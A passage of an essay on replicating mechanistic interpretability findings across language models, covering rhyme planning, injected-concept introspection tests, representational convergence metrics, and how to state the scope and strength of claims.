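A second Anthropic finding proved harder to reproduce. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku can end the next line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues reported that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When they injected a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

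*Planning or Improvisation?* tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word affected the rhyme only when the injection came right before the rhyming word. An injection at the line break strongly affected the next word and nothing later. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme about six words later did not change to match it. The injected word's appearance at the start of the line serves as a positive control, because it shows that the intervention affected the model's output.

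The injection experiments used features from cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders, and the transcoders might have missed the features for a plan. To rule this out, the experimenter replaced Gemma's entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a poem that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. The new line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a switch rate of 1.4%, so any plan at the line break had at most a tiny effect in this model. The other models didn't rhyme reliably enough for the same test.

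Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task needs only a very short plan: to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. But amplifying the features for the planned word made "an" much more likely in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters too. A mechanism can therefore exist in a weak form before the behaviour is reliable, so a model that fails the task is still worth examining if the claim is about how the mechanism develops.

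Even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen report that the models often identified a suitable rhyme in advance without composing the line to lead up to it, although *Planning or Improvisation?* cites their work as having reproduced rhyme planning. Model size may still explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves differently, but in the Qwen3 family the change would have to occur above 14 billion parameters.

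### Replications of the introspection experiments

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude can sometimes notice changes to its own activations. The experimenters added a steering vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said yes and named the concept.

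Lederman and Mahowald (2026) independently repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Detection rates varied by layer, from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen3-235B and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but they ran only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, so the true false positive rates could be as high as 9.5% and 5.8% respectively. This uncertainty doesn't matter at the layers with the highest detection rates, but it makes the lowest rates impossible to interpret.

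The steered Qwen model also agreed with absurd suggestions. At one of the best settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result.

The models were much worse at naming the concept, getting at most 14% right at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but usually can't identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this distinction, finding that detection and identification depend on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B. Some of its authors work at Anthropic, so it is not a fully independent check.

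A replication can confirm a result without confirming its interpretation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. Repeating the same test on more models won't answer this question.

A replication on another model can easily fail because of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, those figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Identical prompts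 therefore don't always give a fair comparison between models. It is better to choose prompts for each model using one set of concepts and test them on another.

The choice of model version matters just as much. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, could tell the difference only after training on preferences between answers. Someone who tested only base models would have wrongly concluded that the finding was specific to Claude.

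### What a failure on a smaller open model can show

How to read a negative result depends on the checks that came with it:

| Model shows the behaviour | Positive control | What the failure means |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either result | The test gives little information about the mechanism behind the behaviour |
| Yes | Fails | The method doesn't work on this model |
| Yes | Passes | In this model, the mechanism is absent from the place tested, or its effect is too small for the test to detect |

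The last row can refute a general claim. If Gemma 2 2B writes rhymes without planning them at the line break, then not all language models that rhyme plan them there. But that wouldn't refute the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may be hundreds of times larger and was trained differently.

Differences between models can also come from the interpretability tools. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, the strongest effect varied by more than six orders of magnitude across combinations of model and transcoder, and it depended more on the transcoder than on the model. In one combination, swapping a single injected feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5 times to 33,860 times. Even then, the probability reached only 0.9%, so such studies should report probabilities as well as ratios.

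Failures to replicate are more informative when the open models are closer to the original. A finding could be absent in a 2-billion-parameter model for many reasons, but if it's also absent in several 400-billion-parameter models that do the task well, size is a much less plausible explanation. The developer could settle the matter faster by running the outside researchers' controls on the original model and publishing the missing steering strength.

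### The case for expecting convergence

If large models become alike, a finding in one would be good evidence about the others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are becoming more alike. They find that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, and suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Trott notes that if this hypothesis is right, we might also expect better models to share more mechanisms.

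Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size can inflate the similarity scores behind this argument. One of these scores is CKA, the measure that Bali and colleagues used for the residual stream. Suppose two models have activations of width d that are pure noise, unrelated to each other and equally variable in every direction. On n inputs, their expected linear CKA is about

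d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two models of width 192 would score 0.16 and two of width 8,192 would score 0.89. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which reduces the inflation, but wider models' scores are still inflated more. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

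To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the inputs of one model so that they no longer matched the other's, and recalculated the best score many times. They took the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as the new zero point:

calibrated score = (observed score − zero point) / (1 − zero point)

Scores below the zero point count as 0. For example, an observed score of 0.60 with a zero point of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

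Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and how good the language model was fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. A local measure, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, had a correlation that stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

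This may be too pessimistic about global similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove the trend, which would leave open whether representations converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

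Other critics question what agreement between models means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores alone can't distinguish a shared representation of the world from a spurious correlation, and calls for tests based on what models do with their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters process inputs in similar ways but diverge in the later computations that produce an answer. Randomly initialised models were even more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity came from their shared architecture. Shuffling the inputs doesn't control for this, because untrained networks can also respond to the same text in related ways. Comparisons between models therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one.

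Even strong convergence of representations would not show that models compute them by the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva found little similarity between the GPT-2 and Pythia families on IOI, although both can do the task. If Gröger and colleagues are right that neighbours carry over between models but distances don't, a finding about which inputs a model treats as similar is more likely to generalise than a probe's threshold or the best strength for a steering vector, which researchers would have to set again for each model.

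## Stating what the finding covers

A researcher who has run several of these tests usually has some passes, some failures and some untested conditions, and the published claim has to fit all three. Psychologists face the same problem. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper state which populations its findings apply to, and why.

A methods section already describes the sample, such as 15 templates and GPT-2 small. The extra statement specifies what the sample is meant to represent, which might be sentences that repeat one of two names, or all sentences with an indirect object. Simons and colleagues accept direct evidence and predictions from theory as grounds for expecting a result to hold more widely, but they want readers to treat a claim that rests on theory alone as not yet supported.

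### The parts of a scope statement

For an interpretability finding, a scope statement needs seven parts:

| Part | What to write | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model instances | Exact names and versions, with the size, checkpoint and seed | Whether the result comes from a base model or a chat model |
| Inputs and sampling | How many templates there were, who wrote them, and how the researcher filled their slots | Whether 10,000 prompts came from 15 sentence frames or 1,000 |
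| Intervention and baseline | Which activations the researcher replaced, what they put in their place, and how a random or untrained control scored | Whether a score of 80% is impressive |
| Measure and threshold | The formula, the pass mark, and when the researcher chose them | Whether the researcher had already seen the results |
| Held-out conditions | The templates, topics, seeds or models that played no part in finding or tuning the result | Whether a pass was a real test |
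| Failures | Every condition in which the finding failed, by how much, and any conditions the researcher dropped | Where the finding stops |
| Expected but untested | Conditions in which the researcher expects the finding to hold, with a reason | Which experiment to run next |

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the edges and the circuit error vary when the prompts are resampled. They also want researchers to justify their settings, to vary the strength of the intervention, and to disclose when a mechanism appears under only one combination of settings.

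A circuit's size should be reported with its score, because a good score at one size can be luck. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with 31 edges, but it rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges. They therefore define a pessimistic score, which is the worst unfaithfulness at the chosen size or any larger one. Such swings are typical of single prompts, but scores at several sizes are also more informative than one score for circuits averaged over prompts.

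*Position* argues that causal claims should also come with their assumptions. For activation patching, it lists three:

- the chosen components account for every causal path;
- patching does not activate dormant parallel paths;
- the measure reflects the behaviour in the claim.

The assumption about dormant paths fails for the IOI circuit because of its Backup Name Movers. The paper recommends that researchers test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

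An audit in the same paper found that none of ten interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. The auditors picked the ten papers deliberately, so these figures don't describe the whole field. A follow-up on 30 papers also reports no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any that existed.

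It helps to predict what will change under untested conditions. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* recommend discussing whether and how findings should vary with the sample's characteristics. An interpretability researcher might predict that a probe will keep its AUROC after fine-tuning but need a new threshold.

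Simons and colleagues suggest that authors close with a stock statement that they have no reason to think anything else matters. This is risky in interpretability because the ablation method or the field labels in a prompt can change the result. Naming the main untested conditions is safer.

### Matching the wording to the method

The verb in a claim can overstate a finding as much as its scope can. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels. Some claims describe an association and others the effect of an intervention. The strongest are counterfactual, meaning that they describe what would have happened otherwise, and the researchers include here any claim that a component is necessary or that a circuit is the only one. These examples follow their scheme:

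| Method | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "A probe can read refusal from layer 12" | "Layer 12 computes refusal" |
| Activation patching | "Patching these heads changes the answer on the tested prompts" | "These heads are the mechanism" |
| Steering vector | "Adding this vector makes refusals more common" | "This vector is the model's refusal variable" |
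| Description of an SAE feature | "The description predicts which new texts activate the feature" | "The feature represents this concept" |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 54% could be read as stronger than the method supports. A language model assigned the labels, and the share fell to 42% when they ran the same model again through an automated pipeline. They also counted words such as "encodes" as strong claims, although many researchers use them loosely. They warn that the figure doesn't show that the findings are wrong. It does suggest that readers often have to guess how much a paper is claiming, and writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" makes the claim somewhat clearer.

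### What each passed test supports

The sentences below assume invented results. Each row covers one level of variation, with everything else unchanged.

| Level passed | What the researcher can write | What the researcher can't write |
|---|---|---|
| Data sample and method settings | "New prompts from the same 15 templates yield nearly the same circuit in GPT-2 small, with either mean or resample ablation" | "GPT-2 small uses this circuit to identify indirect objects" |
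| Wording | "The circuit passes on 20 held-out templates that repeat one of two names" | "The circuit works however the sentence is worded" |
| Topic | "A probe trained on false statements about geography also detects false statements about medicine and history" | "The probe detects lies" |
| Seed | "All nine retrained copies have a head in this role, so at least 72% of retrainings should (95% confidence)" | "This training recipe always produces such a head" |
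| Checkpoint | "The frozen probe works at all six checkpoints tested after step 10,000" | "The probe will survive the next round of fine-tuning" |
| Size | "Heads in this role exist at four sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters" | "Larger models have them too" |
| Family | "Heads in this role exist in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models tested" | "Language models have heads in this role" |

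A finding that holds across templates and, separately, across seeds may not hold when both change. Suppose a circuit passes on 20 new templates in the original network, and its roles recur in nine retrained networks on the original templates. The researcher can't claim that the roles recur when both the seed and the wording change, because nobody has tested a new template in a retrained network. Running a few of the new templates on every seed would test this combination with little extra work.

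### Reading a failed test

A failed test has at least five possible explanations. The table lists them in the order in which it makes sense to check them.

| Explanation | Check that identifies it | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| The original result was noise | The researcher repeats the analysis on the original model with fresh prompts, and the result disappears or is no better than in randomly initialised copies | "The original result did not replicate", followed by a withdrawal of the claim |
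| The behaviour is absent | The full model does no better than guessing in the new condition, even with other prompts | "The model does not do this task here, so the test gives no evidence about the mechanism" |
| The tool failed | A positive control fails in the new condition | "The method did not work here, and the result is inconclusive" |
| The function is in other components | A fresh search by role finds components elsewhere that pass the same causal test | "The role recurs, but its location does not" |
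| The mechanism differs | The search finds nothing in that role, and an intervention supports a specific alternative | "This model does the task in another way", with a description of the alternative |

Noise is the first explanation to check because the others assume that the original finding was real. For a circuit, the split-half ceiling shows how much disagreement to expect even when the condition stays the same. If the original list of edges was unstable, for example with a Jaccard score well below the tentative threshold of 0.8, a different list in a new condition is unsurprising. The claim about roles may still hold, and the researcher can test it separately.

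Tools can produce false successes as well as miss things. *Position* describes work by Makelov and colleagues, who patched what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Patching a direction at right angles to it, within the same subspace, produced the same change. If a finding rests on patching one direction and then fails elsewhere, other directions are worth trying in the original model.

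The previous-token heads in Trott's retrained Pythia-14M models may illustrate a change of location, but only a causal test could confirm that they have the same function. For a probe, refitting it in the new condition replaces the fresh search.

Researchers are most likely to go wrong when they claim that the mechanism differs. The search may have left out the right components, so failing to find the original mechanism is not evidence of a different one. Unless an intervention supports a specific alternative, researchers can accurately report only that they did not find the original mechanism, along with the smallest effect their search could have detected.

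If a finding fails to hold in a new test, that counts against the original claim only when the test falls within the claim's stated scope. Otherwise, the failure helps to show where the finding stops holding. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* points out that people can interpret differences in procedure flexibly after the fact, so it is often impossible to settle whether a second study was a direct replication. Stating the scope in advance removes this ambiguity.

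Researchers can abuse scope statements by redrawing the limits after every failure, just as they could define a task as whatever engages the circuit. If a researcher excludes sentences that begin with a subordinate clause because the circuit failed on them, they need to test the narrower claim on new templates, both with and without an opening subordinate clause.

### Correcting an overstated claim

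Here is an overstated version of the IOI finding:

> Language models identify indirect objects with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

Suppose a researcher tests it. Before starting, they decide that the circuit passes on a template if it keeps between 80% and 120% of the full model's logit difference, with everything else mean-ablated. In other networks, at least one head must have a copy score above 90%, and swapping the signal for which name is repeated must change the model's preference on at least 90% of prompts. **All the results in this table are invented.**

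| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| 20 random splits of the original prompts, GPT-2 small | The same heads nearly always recur, but the edges have a mean Jaccard index of only 0.62 |
| 24 held-out templates, GPT-2 small | The model can do the task on 22. Of the 18 that repeat one name, the circuit passes on 17 (84% to 108%) and keeps 61% on the other. On the four that repeat both names, it keeps 135% to 220% |
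| Five retrained copies, original templates | Four pass. In the fifth, the best copy score is 86% |
| Family A, one model with 400 million parameters, original templates | Passes, with the swap changing the preference on 94% of prompts |
| Family B, one model with 1 billion parameters, original templates | The model does the task, but no head passes and the swap works on 7% of prompts. Patching the whole residual stream at the last token works on 99% |

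The circuit does well on new wording when only one name is repeated. If the 18 templates are a random sample of such sentences, we can be 95% confident that the circuit would pass on at least 76% of all such sentences. It clearly fails on the four templates with two repeated names, because the isolated circuit prefers the right name much more strongly than the full model does.

Four of the five retrained copies passed, but the lower bound on the share of retrained models with such heads is only 34%, which is too low to support the claim that most have them. The fifth copy fell just short of the threshold, and the report should include its score so that readers don't assume the heads were completely absent.

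Family B shows the behaviour and the positive control works, so neither a missing behaviour nor a failed control explains the failure. The function could be in the feed-forward networks, or the model might use another algorithm. The researcher searched only attention heads and has no evidence for either explanation.

The corrected claim needs only two sentences:

> In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads account for most of the model's preference for the right name in sentences that repeat only the wrong name. Heads with the same role exist in four of five retrained copies and in one of the two other model families tested.

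The scope statement gives the details:

With all other heads mean-ablated, the 26 heads keep 84% to 108% of the logit difference on 17 of 18 held-out templates and 61% on the remaining one. They do not explain the model's behaviour on four templates that repeat both names. These figures exclude two further templates on which the model could not do the task. The list of heads applies only to the released GPT-2 small, and the connections between them vary with the sample of prompts. The tests on retrained copies and other families used only the original templates. One family B model does the task, but a search of its attention heads found none in this role. The search did not cover feed-forward networks. Larger models in family A probably have such heads, because roles have recurred across sizes in Pythia, but this is untested.

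### Does every study need all of this?

One objection is that full testing is too demanding for exploratory work, and that for many models the necessary seeds and checkpoints don't exist. Trott replies that generalisation still matters when it is hard to study, but that no single study has to test every axis of correspondence. A study of layer position, for example, doesn't need training checkpoints. Joshi and colleagues accept that exploration may only need a method that works, but argue that safety-critical uses require knowing why it works and when it will stop working.

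Some of the tests also take little extra computation. A researcher who saves every edge's score on every prompt can split or bootstrap the prompts by averaging the saved scores again, without rerunning the model. For 1,000 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the scores take up about 130 megabytes. Checking whether each resulting circuit is faithful still requires new runs. Testing five seeds and several model families can be a burden, but a researcher who limits the claim to one model doesn't need to do it.

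The other objection is that long qualifications hide the result, which is a fair complaint about papers with a dozen vague caveats. Adding "may" to a claim is especially unhelpful, because it doesn't tell the reader which models or prompts are in doubt. The example above avoids hiding the result by putting the main limits in the claim itself and the rest in a separate paragraph. Simons and colleagues also advise leaving out limits that nearly every reader would already assume.

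Incentives may lead researchers to overstate findings more than lack of space does. Simons and colleagues note that broad claims are easier to publish, but argue that stating a finding's scope also benefits authors, because it makes a successful replication more likely and protects them from embarrassment if the finding turns out to be narrow. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason, since in Joshi and colleagues' pilot study, 53% of claims in abstracts were worded too strongly, the same share as in the rest of the papers.

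How much testing is enough should depend on what people will do with the claim. The following minimum is a proposal, not an accepted standard:

| Kind of claim | Minimum tests |
|---|---|
| Exploratory: something happens in one model on certain prompts | A check of the behaviour, the split-half ceiling, a random or untrained control, and five held-out templates |
| General: models of a certain kind share a mechanism | The exploratory tests, plus 20 held-out templates, five further seeds, two further sizes, and two families from other developers, with the pass criteria written down beforehand |
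| Safety-relevant: people will rely on the finding to monitor or change a particular model | The exploratory tests on that model, plus 20 held-out templates, several held-out topics and settings, error rates at a fixed threshold, inputs designed to defeat the finding, and a repeat of the frozen test after every update |

The safety-relevant row leaves out other seeds and families because the claim concerns one model. Five seeds are just enough to support a claim about most retrainings, if all five pass. The numbers of templates and families are more arbitrary, and large differences between templates in a pilot study would be a reason to use more than 20 templates.

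*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines and suggests a stricter rule, that every confirmed claim should pass its tests on inputs unlike those used to find it. If technical barriers prevent a recommended test, the guidelines would include an estimate of how uncertain the claim is, and the claim could be marked "largely uncertain". The same label would suit a general claim about a model whose developer has released only one seed.
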